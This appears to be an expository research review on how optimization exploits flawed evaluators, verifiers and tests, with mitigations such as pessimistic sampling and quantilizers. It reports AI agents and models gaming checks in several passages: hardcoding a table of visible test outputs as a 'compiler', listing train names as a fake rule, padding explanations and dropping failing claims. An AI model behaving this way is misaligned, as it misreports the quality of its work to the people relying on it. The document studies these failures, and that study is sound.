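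One result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the method used since 1969. Anyone can check the new method exactly by working through the algebra. Many other problems involve distances, areas or integrals, which a program usually computes approximately.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found it was very good at exploiting loose checks. In one problem, it had to find a polygon in which every corner is exactly the same distance from four others. The check allowed for tiny rounding errors, so AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place.

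If the check treats two distances as equal when they differ by less than a billionth, any four corners within a ten-billionth of one another will count as the same distance from every other corner. A polygon with corners clustered this way gets a high score without solving the problem.

A loose numerical check makes the same mistake every time, so a search that finds the mistake can return to it and build on it. The researchers removed the tolerance, either by using exact arithmetic or by computing a range that is certain to contain the true value and scoring the worst case in that range. Writing a check that the search couldn't exploit took considerable human effort.

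### Visible tests and hidden requirements

Software tests have another gap, because they can cover only some of the ways people will use a program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with 30 large programming tasks, from a simple file parser to an operating system kernel. AI agents received a written specification and visible tests, and could keep revising their code to pass those tests. The researchers then ran hidden tests on the code.

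The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and for every task the researchers had a reference program that passed both sets.

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. The pass rate of Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on the search strategy. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of the visible test inputs and their expected outputs.

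The gap was larger for larger programs. On tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, it never exceeded 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning the code passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. One likely reason is that features can interact in many ways. A program with 20 features has 190 pairs of features and 1,140 trios, but the tasks had an average of only 59 visible tests.

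Longer search didn't close the gap. For Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the typical gap grew at later steps, and the worst cases often got worse. No search strategy was clearly safest. Tree search gave Codex its best hidden-test results, but it gave OpenCode, an open-source agent, its largest gap. Keeping the version with the best visible score had the opposite effect on these two agents.

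Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That seems too strong, because an honest attempt whose features don't work together would also fail the hidden tests. Whatever its cause, the gap shows how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the code.

### Two checks that accept different things

A check can be exact and still test the wrong property. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) showed this with puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

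The researchers trained two copies of the same language model, changing only the verifier. One verifier applied the model's answer to the trains in the puzzle and checked that every label was correct, so an answer that listed the eastbound trains by name could pass. The other verifier first renamed all the trains and cars, so a list of names would fail while a real rule, such as one about red cars, would still work.

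With the first verifier, the model began midway through training to produce answers that passed the original puzzle but failed once the names changed, and these became more common as training continued. With the second verifier, the difference between results on the original and renamed puzzles stayed close to zero. Both verifiers correctly checked the property they tested, but only the second required the model to do what the researchers wanted.

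They also tested existing models. Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, whose training used automatic checks as rewards, sometimes listed the trains instead of finding a rule. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. GPT-5 mini did so 0, 32 and 84 times at low, medium and high reasoning effort. In some answers, the list was written to look like a rule. These models differ in many other ways, so the training experiment is better evidence of the cause, although it used only one kind of puzzle.

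Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no monitor can detect wrongly accepted answers from the training record alone. When a verifier accepts a wrong answer, every reward, and therefore every change to the model, is the same as if the answer were right, so someone has to audit some of the accepted answers by other means. In the paper's experiments, using such audits to adjust the training made wrongly accepted answers less common and right ones more common.

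### Whether the statement says what people meant

Mathematicians face the same problem when they write a theorem in Lean. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, under which a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version omits the word "positive", and Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so setting a, b and c to 0 gives a counterexample.

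People would soon notice this mistake, because Lean would never accept a proof. A true statement that is too easy is more dangerous. If the Lean version required a, b and c to be positive and c to be smaller than a, it would have a one-line proof, since a^n alone is larger than c^n. Lean would accept that proof, even though it doesn't prove Fermat's theorem.

An expert can spot such errors in a short statement, but some statements are very long. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all, and considers the proof the best evidence that they are right. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false,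 and so impossible to prove.

Of 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

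The written argument can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI asked to translate a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The formal proof still establishes the statement written in Lean, but it doesn't confirm the written argument.

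### Whether the result matters

OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) has a correct Lean statement, but its algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best bound improves on trying every possibility only when the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

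The advantage probably takes so long to appear because the factor log log n / √log n in the exponent shrinks slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 65,536 and still 0.66 when n is 2^100. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods practical solvers already use.

The result still matters a great deal to theorists, who had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments no longer work, although their conclusions may be true for other reasons. Lean can confirm the bound, but people have to judge how important it is.

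Experts also have to work out why a proof succeeds. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes the company's manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. The Lean code proves the Riemann hypothesis, and Rubinstein used several AI models to write a 265-page guide to the argument for human readers. The guide's November 22 draft doesn't yet explain the whole argument, because it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims and doesn't fully prove any of them.

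## Conditions and limits that keep search reliable

A search can still get good results from an imperfect evaluator when no exact checker makes the final decision. This depends on how often the policy proposes good answers, how hard the search optimizes for the evaluator's scores, and whether true results are ever used to correct those scores.

### How often the policy proposes good answers

An evaluator can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the best answers if those answers are rare. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this limits every method of choosing among a policy's answers. In their setting, a program can draw any number of answers and get the evaluator's score for each one, but it never has access to the true reward.

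The limit depends on the evaluator's mean squared error over the policy's ordinary answers, ε², and on a number C that compares the policy π with a better policy π* that we would like to match:

C = the average of π*(y) / π(y) over answers y drawn from π*

If answers are either right or wrong, and π* is the same policy with its wrong answers removed, C is 1 divided by the policy's chance of being right. For example, C = 100 means the policy is right 1 time in 100. A larger C means the policy has worse coverage.

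Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a problem on which the method's average true reward falls short of π*'s by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, C is 100 and the evaluator's typical error is .05. Then ε² is .0025, C · ε² is .25, its square root is .5, and the loss is at least .125, or two and a half times the typical error.

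The loss can be this large because all of the evaluator's error may fall on the 1% of answers that are right. If 99% of the scores are exact and the other 1% are off by .5, the mean squared error is .01 × .25 = .0025, which gives the same typical error of .05. This evaluator would look accurate in a test on ordinary answers, even though it is off by half the scale on every right answer.

Drawing more candidates can't lower the limit, but halving the evaluator's error halves it, as does making correct answers four times as common. The limit describes the worst case, so an evaluator whose errors are spread evenly over all answers may do much less harm.

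### Why best-of-N gets worse past some N

Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are right and worth .9, and the rest are worth nothing. The evaluator scores every answer exactly, except for one worthless answer in 10,000, which it scores 1. Its typical error is only .01, but best-of-N still fails when N is large enough:

| N | Chance that a flawed answer is among the candidates | Average true value of the choice |
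|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | .09 |
| 10 | 0.1% | .59 |
| 100 | 1% | .89 |
| 1,000 | 10% | .81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | .33 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | .00 |

This decline only requires a rare wrong answer that the evaluator scores above a right one. It doesn't require heavy-tailed errors, since no score here is above 1.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough N, the loss from best-of-N is at most a constant times

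C · log(1/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

The term on the left shrinks as N grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The term on the right grows because best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely as under the policy, so the mean squared error on the answers it chooses can be up to N times as large. In the example, N · ε² is 0.01 when N is 100 but 1 when N is 10,000, which allows an error as large as the whole scale.

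A developer can look for the N that best balances the two terms. Huang and colleagues show that even with that N, best-of-N's worst-case loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the lower limit for any method shrinks in proportion to ε. Ignoring constants, if ε is .001, the loss is .01 for best-of-N and the limit is .001. The best N may also differ from one prompt to the next, and a developer usually can't find it without true results. When answers are only right or wrong, a well-chosen N brings best-of-N close to the limit.

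### A sampling rule that doesn't get worse

In best-of-N, the number of candidates controls both how many good answers the program finds and how far it can exploit the evaluator. Huang and colleagues' pessimistic sampling rule separates the two. It multiplies each answer's probability under the policy by

max(0, (score − λ) / β)

The developer chooses β, which sets the degree of pessimism, and the program estimates the cutoff λ that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. It then draws answers from the policy one at a time, accepts each with a chance proportional to this factor, and stops at the first one accepted. It never accepts an answer that scores below λ, and a high score can raise an answer's probability only by a limited factor.

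With β = .05 in the example above, λ is about .40. Right answers become about 10 times as likely as before, and flawed ones about 12 times as likely. The program then returns a flawed answer about once in 830 attempts, and its choice is worth .90 on average. Drawing a million candidates wouldn't change these results, whereas best-of-a-million would almost certainly return a flawed answer.

With a suitable β, this rule comes within a constant factor of the limit for all methods, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. The experiments, which used a small language model (Phi-3-Mini), four reward models and up to 8,192 candidates, are less decisive. On GSM8K, the smallest reward model made best-of-N 5.6% less accurate than a single answer, while the pessimistic rule was 0.9% more accurate. With the largest reward model, best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%.

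Even these results favour the new rule, because they compare it at its best β with best-of-N at an untuned N. Many of the differences across tasks were also too small to be statistically significant. The rule seems most useful when the reward model is poor and nobody knows when to stop drawing candidates.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed record of past actions and can't try new ones, so it can't use new experience to correct a value estimate that is too high. A standard remedy is pessimism, in which the program subtracts a larger penalty from less certain estimates and chooses the action with the highest remaining value.

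Subtracting a penalty from each score limits regret if no score is wrong by more than its penalty. Suppose the best candidate is worth .80 and has a penalty of .05. Its score is at least .75, so its penalized score is at least .70. The program chooses the candidate with the highest penalized score, which must also be at least .70. That candidate is worth at least .70, because a penalized score never exceeds the true value. Regret is therefore at most .10, twice the penalty on the best candidate, even if thousands of other candidates have greatly inflated scores.

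If the best candidate is unfamiliar and has a penalty of .40, the same argument gives no guarantee, because twice .40 is .80. Pessimism is sure to work only when some good options are familiar.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied such a penalty to best-of-N. They trained a small network on a language model's ordinary answers to predict how the reward model represents each answer internally. The network predicts well for familiar answers and badly for unusual ones, so its prediction error can serve as the penalty. They trained it only on GSM8K problems, then tested it there and on two harder sets:

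| How the program chose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, at its best N | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model, N = 512 | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty, N = 512 | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, N = 512 | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked best, so these results reflect the reward model's weakness as much as the penalty's effectiveness. Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty lowered it to 996th.

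Larger networks predicted the reward model's representations more accurately but led to slightly worse choices, probably because they also predicted well for unusual answers, which made those answers harder to detect.

Yu and colleagues criticise the pessimistic sampling rule as too conservative because it holds back good unusual answers along with bad ones, but their own penalty can do the same. Suppose an unfamiliar option scores .80 and a familiar one, scored correctly, .70. Avoiding the unfamiliar option gains .10 on average if the evaluator overrates such options by .20, but loses .05 if it overrates them by only .05. Banning rare teams in *Heroes of the Storm* lost more than it gained because the evaluator didn't overrate them enough to justify the ban.

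If an unfamiliar option could cause a disaster, its estimated value might be only slightly too high on average and still leave out a rare but enormous loss. A developer could reasonably give up some expected value to avoid that loss.

### Quantilizers

Another way to limit the damage is to optimize less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a model in which a sufficiently capable agent that fully maximizes a flawed objective causes a catastrophe. In the same model, optimizing that objective weakly enough gives better results than ignoring it.

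Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a precise form of mild optimization in a 2016 paper, *Quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each ordinary action, such as those a person might take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top-ranked ones that together have probability q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

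Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates the property that makes this safe. The probability Q(a) that a quantilizer takes action a is never more than

D(a) / q

If one in a million ordinary actions would cause a disaster, then with q = 1% the chance of a disaster is at most .000001 / .01 = .0001, or one in 10,000. This holds even if the evaluator gives disasters its highest scores. Similarly, the expected amount of any hidden harm is at most 100 times the amount expected under the base distribution.

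A program can apply this rule by drawing 10,000 ordinary actions and picking one at random from the 100 that score highest. The draws contain .01 disasters on average. Even if a disaster always ranks in the top 100, the program picks it 1 time in 100, so the overall chance of disaster is again .01 × .01 = .0001.

Best-of-100 has the same limit, because 100 draws include a disaster in at most 1 in 10,000 runs. But its choice averages the 99.0th percentile of ordinary actions by score, while the 1% quantilizer's averages the 99.5th. Taylor proved that no method that guarantees the same limit on unknown harms can have a higher expected score than the quantilizer. The quantilizer's limit also stays the same if a program draws more candidates, whereas best-of-10,000 could raise the chance of a disaster to about 1%.

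Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a rule of the same form for language models. They measure success by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer is better than a fresh one from the policy. By that measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method, up to a logarithmic factor. Choosing at random from the top 1/M of the answers does about as well, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. These results are less reassuring where disasters are possible, because a disastrous answer lowers the win rate no more than a slightly worse one does.

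### What a quantilizer needs and gives up

The quantilizer's limit on risk depends on how safe its base distribution is. If one in 1,000 actions drawn from that distribution is disastrous, a 1% quantilizer may cause a disaster up to 10% of the time.

A natural choice is a model trained to imitate people, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why an imitator may not be safe even if the people are. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out many things that people would never do, so it gives them some probability, and an optimizer can then seek them out. The paper's theorem applies to agents with a limit on KL divergence, not to quantilizers, but a quantilizer would also multiply the imitator's mistaken probabilities.

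In a test of this idea, a language model played a teacher in conversations with a student. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. With a KL limit of 20 for the whole conversation, the trained teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated an empty reply as neutral. Even with a limit of 10, the teacher often said nothing. Another language model preferred the original teacher in 85% to 89% of comparisons.

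Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that considers every plausible model of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person what to do. If one of the plausible models is correct, an action that people would never take gets a probability of zero, and optimization within a KL limit cannot raise it. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

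*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a related guarantee for an agent that sometimes hands control to trusted mentors. If one of the agent's parameters is large enough, its optimizing part will never be the first to take any given kind of action that has a simple description. So if "catastrophe" has such a description and the mentors never cause one, neither will the optimizer. The guarantee would also stop the optimizer from being the first to try a good kind of action that has a simple description.

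The quantilizer's limit can also weaken over a series of decisions. Suppose two actions are harmless separately but disastrous together, and people take both one time in a million. A 1% quantilizer that makes each decision separately can make the pair up to 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely, which raises the chance of disaster to as much as 1%. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's proposal, acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids the multiplication. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient way to do something similar for decisions with many steps when the unknown harm is a penalty at each step.

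The limit also assumes that the effects missing from the score are harms, or at least that any missing benefits are bounded. Suppose half of ordinary actions do 100 units of hidden good and the other half do 100 units of hidden harm. The base distribution is harmless on average, but the highest-scoring 1% might all be harmful. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

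Carey also trained quantilizers on the best-scoring human demonstrations and tested them on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a video pinball game, a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers beat a full optimizer on all three tasks, but they did somewhat worse than plain imitation on two, including pinball, the only task where the theory gives a guarantee. These quantilizers learned from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated the ones in the theorems.

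Even an ideal quantilizer seldom chooses the rarest good options, because the limit on how often it takes rare harmful actions applies equally to rare good ones. If a person would play AlphaGo's move 37 with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a 1% quantilizer based on human play would choose it at most 1% of the time, however highly the evaluator scored it.

### Retraining on what the search finds

Pessimism and quantilizers leave the evaluator's errors in place and limit their effects. Retraining the evaluator on the search's own choices can remove them.

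In the best-of-N example above, one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score. People checking randomly sampled answers would need about 10,000 checks on average to find one of these, whereas each check of a best-of-10,000 winner has a 63% chance of finding one. The answers that search selects are therefore among the most useful data for correcting the evaluator.

In self-play, the search steers towards positions that the value function overrates, and the results of those games then automatically correct it. The opponent also gains by exploiting any mistake.

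When the network underrates a position, the error is harder to correct, because the search avoids the position and so collects no results there. Programs therefore add some randomness to their training games, but this weakens the play. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes another way to get varied games in chess. After a few visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the search stops updating how often it tries each of the opponent's replies. It then behaves as if the opponent will overlook whatever a longer search would reveal, which leads it to positions where the network's initial evaluation is wrong.

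For a similar mix of wins, draws and losses, the resulting games were up to 70 Elo points stronger than ordinary training games. Joshi did not train a program this way from the start, but expects that one could learn from hundreds of thousands of such games instead of tens of millions, and that it might be harder to exploit. KataGo kept losing to new attacks after training on old ones, so retraining on known errors may not remove similar ones.

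Outside games, somebody has to supply the true results for the options that the search chose. These results must also be independent of the evaluator. If the labels come from a similar model, or from people impressed by the same superficial features, retraining will confirm the evaluator's errors.

Time is often the greatest obstacle. Suppose an evaluator has 50 separate flaws, and each round of search and testing reveals only the flaw that inflates its scores most. Correcting them all might take a few days in a game, but if each round needs a month of laboratory work, the 50 rounds will take more than four years. Testing a varied batch of candidates in each round would reveal several flaws at once, though it would mean testing some candidates with lower scores.

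### Conditions and their costs

| Condition | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The policy often proposes good answers | Large errors on the few answers that matter | A better policy, since more search can't make up for poor coverage |
| N is small enough | Rare answers with inflated scores | Some good answers never appear, and finding the best N takes true results |
| Pessimistic sampling | Decline as the number of candidates grows | A well-chosen β, and little or no gain when the reward model is good |
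| A penalty on unfamiliar answers | Overestimates far from the training data | Good answers that happen to be unusual |
| A quantilizer | Rare disasters that the evaluator can't recognise | A safe base distribution and most of the rarest good options |
| Asking for help when uncertain | Actions that trusted people would never take | People's time, and a method that nobody can yet run in practice |
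| Retraining on the search's choices | Errors that search would otherwise keep exploiting | Independent results for those choices, over many rounds |

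## Detecting errors when there is no final outcome

Detecting an error in an evaluator's score requires evidence from another source, such as a logical rule that the scores must obey, another evaluator, a later result, or an expert. That source must not share the evaluator's mistakes. Sample splitting, for example, fails when the models trained on separate samples make the same error.

Most of these methods detect overclaim, because that only requires showing that a chosen candidate is worse than its score indicates. Regret is harder to detect because the better candidate may be one that nobody has looked at.

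### Consistency checks

Suppose that before the 2026 football World Cup, a forecasting model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so its chance of winning can't be the higher of the two. The forecasts are 10 percentage points apart, so at least one of them must be off by 5 points or more. We would know this before any match was played, but we wouldn't know whether the first forecast was wrong, the second, or both.

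This is a version of an example from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023). Their method needs a rule that if the inputs are related in a certain way, the true answers must be related in a certain way too. The rule can hold even if nobody knows the true answers. A program then looks for inputs where the evaluator's answers break the rule.

Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which a record can't do. When they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions, it was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

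They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, with 400 search nodes per position. Its scores run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Each of these changes should leave the score about the same:

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than .1 | Scores differ by more than .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | .09% |
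| Playing the program's own best move | 400,000 | 2.6% | .03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | .4% | .01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | .07% | under .01% |

Large failures were rare but serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, which allowed White to checkmate, Leela's estimate fell to 0%.

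Random sampling understates how easily a search can find positions where Leela's outputs are inconsistent. A genetic algorithm designed to look for these failures found up to nine times as many. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

A consistent evaluator can still be wrong. A forecaster that gave all 48 World Cup teams the same chances would pass the group-stage check but be useless. Developers can also remove an inconsistency without correcting the underlying error. If a chess program averaged its scores over all eight orientations of a board, it would always pass the rotation check, even where the average was badly wrong.

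### Second evaluators and ensembles

A second evaluator can catch errors that a consistency check misses, as long as it doesn't make the same errors as the first. If two evaluators each accept 10% of bad proposals and their mistakes are unrelated, the second will reject 90% of the bad proposals that the first accepts.

Now suppose half of each evaluator's mistakes come from a flaw in data that both trained on. About 5.3% of bad proposals will get past both evaluators, so the second catches only 47% of the first one's mistakes. A third evaluator trained on the same data would lower the 5.3% to 5.0%, and adding more would not lower it further. If a search looks for proposals that all three accept, nearly all the bad ones it finds will have been accepted because of the shared flaw. This is why an ensemble gave so little protection against faulty statistics in the drafting study.

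Models from different companies may also have more in common than they appear to. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) tries out a way to test research questions against the historical record in astronomy. Two human raters and several language models labelled the same 90 items. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two leading models from different companies chose the same label for 67 items, which gave a kappa of .60. The kappa for the two people was only .17.

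One of the people wasn't an expert, which may explain part of the difference. The result also doesn't measure shared errors, because nobody knows the right labels. But it shows that two models can agree strongly on a question where people hardly agree, so the models' agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

*OpenProblemBench* (2026) has the same difficulty. It tests AI systems on 82 unsolved questions in mathematics and theoretical physics, and uses AI models to judge the answers. Every judge gave the highest solve rate to the same system, Astra. According to the paper, the judges may share errors, and their agreement doesn't show how often they accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

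A second evaluator is more informative if nobody has optimized against it. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, proposes scoring a robot's policy before and after training with both the verifier that supplied the training reward and a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against. If the training verifier's score rises from .40 to .80 while the panel's rises from .40 to .50, the panel confirms a quarter of the gain. The rest may come from the policy exploiting flaws in the training verifier. Similar gains on both are less conclusive, since the panel may share those flaws.

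### Late and partial outcomes

Real results don't have this problem, even if they are few or late. The simplest method is to record the evaluator's predictions and compare them with what happens afterwards. The drafting researchers did this with later matches, but those matches provided little evidence about the more unusual teams that only the search would have chosen.

Testing the search's own choices avoids that gap, and a small sample can reveal a large overestimate. Suppose an evaluator predicts that 80% of its chosen designs will work, but only 60% do. A laboratory that tests 25 of them will find about 15 that work instead of the predicted 20. That shortfall is 2.5 standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If 75% of the designs work, the laboratory needs about 400 tests for equally strong evidence.

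In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) compared ways of choosing which candidates to test. Their smallest experiment involved searching for a hidden program made of four simple operations, such as doubling or squaring a number. Running a candidate on eight inputs showed exactly how good it was. The learned evaluator used only information about which operations a candidate contained and which were next to each other.

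With 2,048 candidates, the one that did best when run was right on 83% of the inputs on average, while the one the learned evaluator chose was right on 10%. Reddy and Karmakar then trained the evaluator on real results. Testing the candidates it rated highest took about a tenth as many tests as testing random ones to get the same improvement. It also worked better than testing the candidates with the least certain ratings, probably because the evaluator can give wrong ratings with high confidence.

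They found a similar pattern when they trained a language model to write programs. With a fixed reward model, the predicted reward kept rising while the reward from running the programs fell by 90%. When they kept updating the same reward model with a 10% stream of real results, the trained model's actual reward was six times as high as with the fixed one. Updating it with the same number of labels from a language model judge worked less well, so the benefit came from the real results and not just from having more labels.

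Knowing when to start testing more is harder. Reddy and Karmakar proposed an alarm that goes off when the average gap between predictions and real results gets too large, but it failed its first test. The average can also stay small even when the few candidates that search picks are enormously overrated.

Some claims can be tested without waiting for the final outcome. In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) studied an AI agent that designs machine-learning programs and explains its choices. If the agent says that an input matters, a verifier removes that input, retrains the program and measures how much accuracy drops. The agent's score is roughly the average drop over all its claims.

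An agent could exploit this by making fewer claims. If it makes eight claims and only two matter, dropping the other six would quadruple its score without changing the program. The agent didn't do this in the researchers' original set-up, but that is weak evidence that agents won't. The verifier's contribution to the search objective was less than 9% as large as the ordinary variation in accuracy, so the agent had almost no reason to exploit it.

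They then made the verifier's contribution more than 40 times as large as that variation. The agent still didn't shorten its lists, although it did when they told it to. The feedback never included the number of claims the agent had made, and each run had fewer than 20 rounds, so the agent might still discover in a longer search that it can gain by shortening its lists.

Letting the agent use the verifier before submitting its answer was more harmful. On four of six tasks, it made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed, while its explanations generally became less faithful on new data. The study used one model and three runs per setting, and part of the decline may come from how the score treats small programs. Still, an agent that can test its claims in advance may achieve a high pass rate just by leaving out the ones that fail.

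### Test worlds with known truth

Researchers can also build a small test environment in which every true answer is known, train a model there with a flawed verifier, and observe the results. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* with rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions.

Each set of rules considers ten facts about an action, such as the tool used and the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations, so a program can check them all and list exactly which facts were enough to settle each decision. The researchers trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to explain decisions by citing these facts. An exact verifier scored each explanation on precision (the share of cited facts that mattered) and recall (the share of necessary facts the model cited). If three facts settle a decision and the model cites those three plus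 five others, precision is 3/8, recall is 1, and the combined score is 0.55.

The researchers then built seven kinds of flawed verifier and trained the model with each one, while the exact verifier scored every answer in the background. Before training, they also audited the flawed verifiers on pairs of explanations of known quality. The *selection error* is how often a verifier prefers the worse explanation, with ties counting as half. The model's true score was .73 at the start, and two scores in the table mean two runs:

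| Verifier used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | .84, .91 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | .50 | .71 |
| Checks whether the cited facts would settle the decision | .21 | .67, .64 |
| Scores recall but not precision | .13 | .69 |
| Misreads each fact 15% of the time | .14 | .68, .65 |
| Can't tell certain similar facts apart | .03 | .84, .81 |
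| Uses rules with one missing | about .02 to .04 | .88, .84 |
| Language model as judge | .09 | .87 |

The model learned to exploit two of these verifiers, the settling check and the recall score, by padding its explanations with more and more facts, which neither verifier penalises. With the settling check, the flawed score reached .94 on new sets of rules while the true score fell to .67.

The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every answer the maximum score, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps. Random misreadings wasted some of the training signal. The missing rule did no harm because the verifier still ranked most explanations correctly, even though leaving out the most important rule changes about 10% of all decisions.

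The audit predicted these patterns well. Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the loss of true score, compared with training on the exact verifier, as roughly

β · s · u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that teach the model anything. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that score explanations too high on average and .77 for those that score them too low. With s = .2 and u = .5, the predicted loss is .18 for a verifier that overrates and .08 for one that underrates. Overrating does more harm because it rewards a bad behaviour that the model can learn, while underrating mostly withholds reward from good behaviour.

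The language model judge was a useful test of the audit. Its scores were too high at the start of training, so the researchers informally expected the model being trained to exploit it. The audit showed that the judge had little selection error and a slight tendency to underrate, and training with it worked about as well as training with the exact verifier.

The researchers fitted the formula after the first set of runs, so its close fit to those runs isn't a prediction. They then repeated the work with different software and a second language model. The settling check lowered the true score in all ten new runs, clearly in seven, and overrating again did more harm than underrating. But the losses were only .02 to .10, compared with about .22 in the first set, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The audit can therefore suggest which verifiers a model will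 exploit, but not how much this will lower the true score.

Another test could easily have missed the padding. On real access rules from public software, the model that had learned to pad got the highest overall score, because citing nearly everything scores well there. This kind of audit also covers only the flaws that somebody thought to include, and a search may find others.

### Critique and debate

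A long argument may contain one bad step that a judge would never find without help. If a critic points to the step, the judge only has to check that one. Debate uses this by having one AI system defend a claim while another attacks it.

Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps. The defender states what the argument has established by the halfway point. If the critic accepts that statement, any error must be in the second half, and otherwise it must be in the first. Ten rounds of halving leave a single step, which the judge can check. A false claim should then be harder to defend than a true one, because every argument for a false claim contains a flaw that the critic could find.

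This doesn't work if the judge can't decide the last step or if the critic has the same blind spot as the defender. Many claims also don't divide into steps that anyone could check separately, such as the claim that one research question is more important than another.

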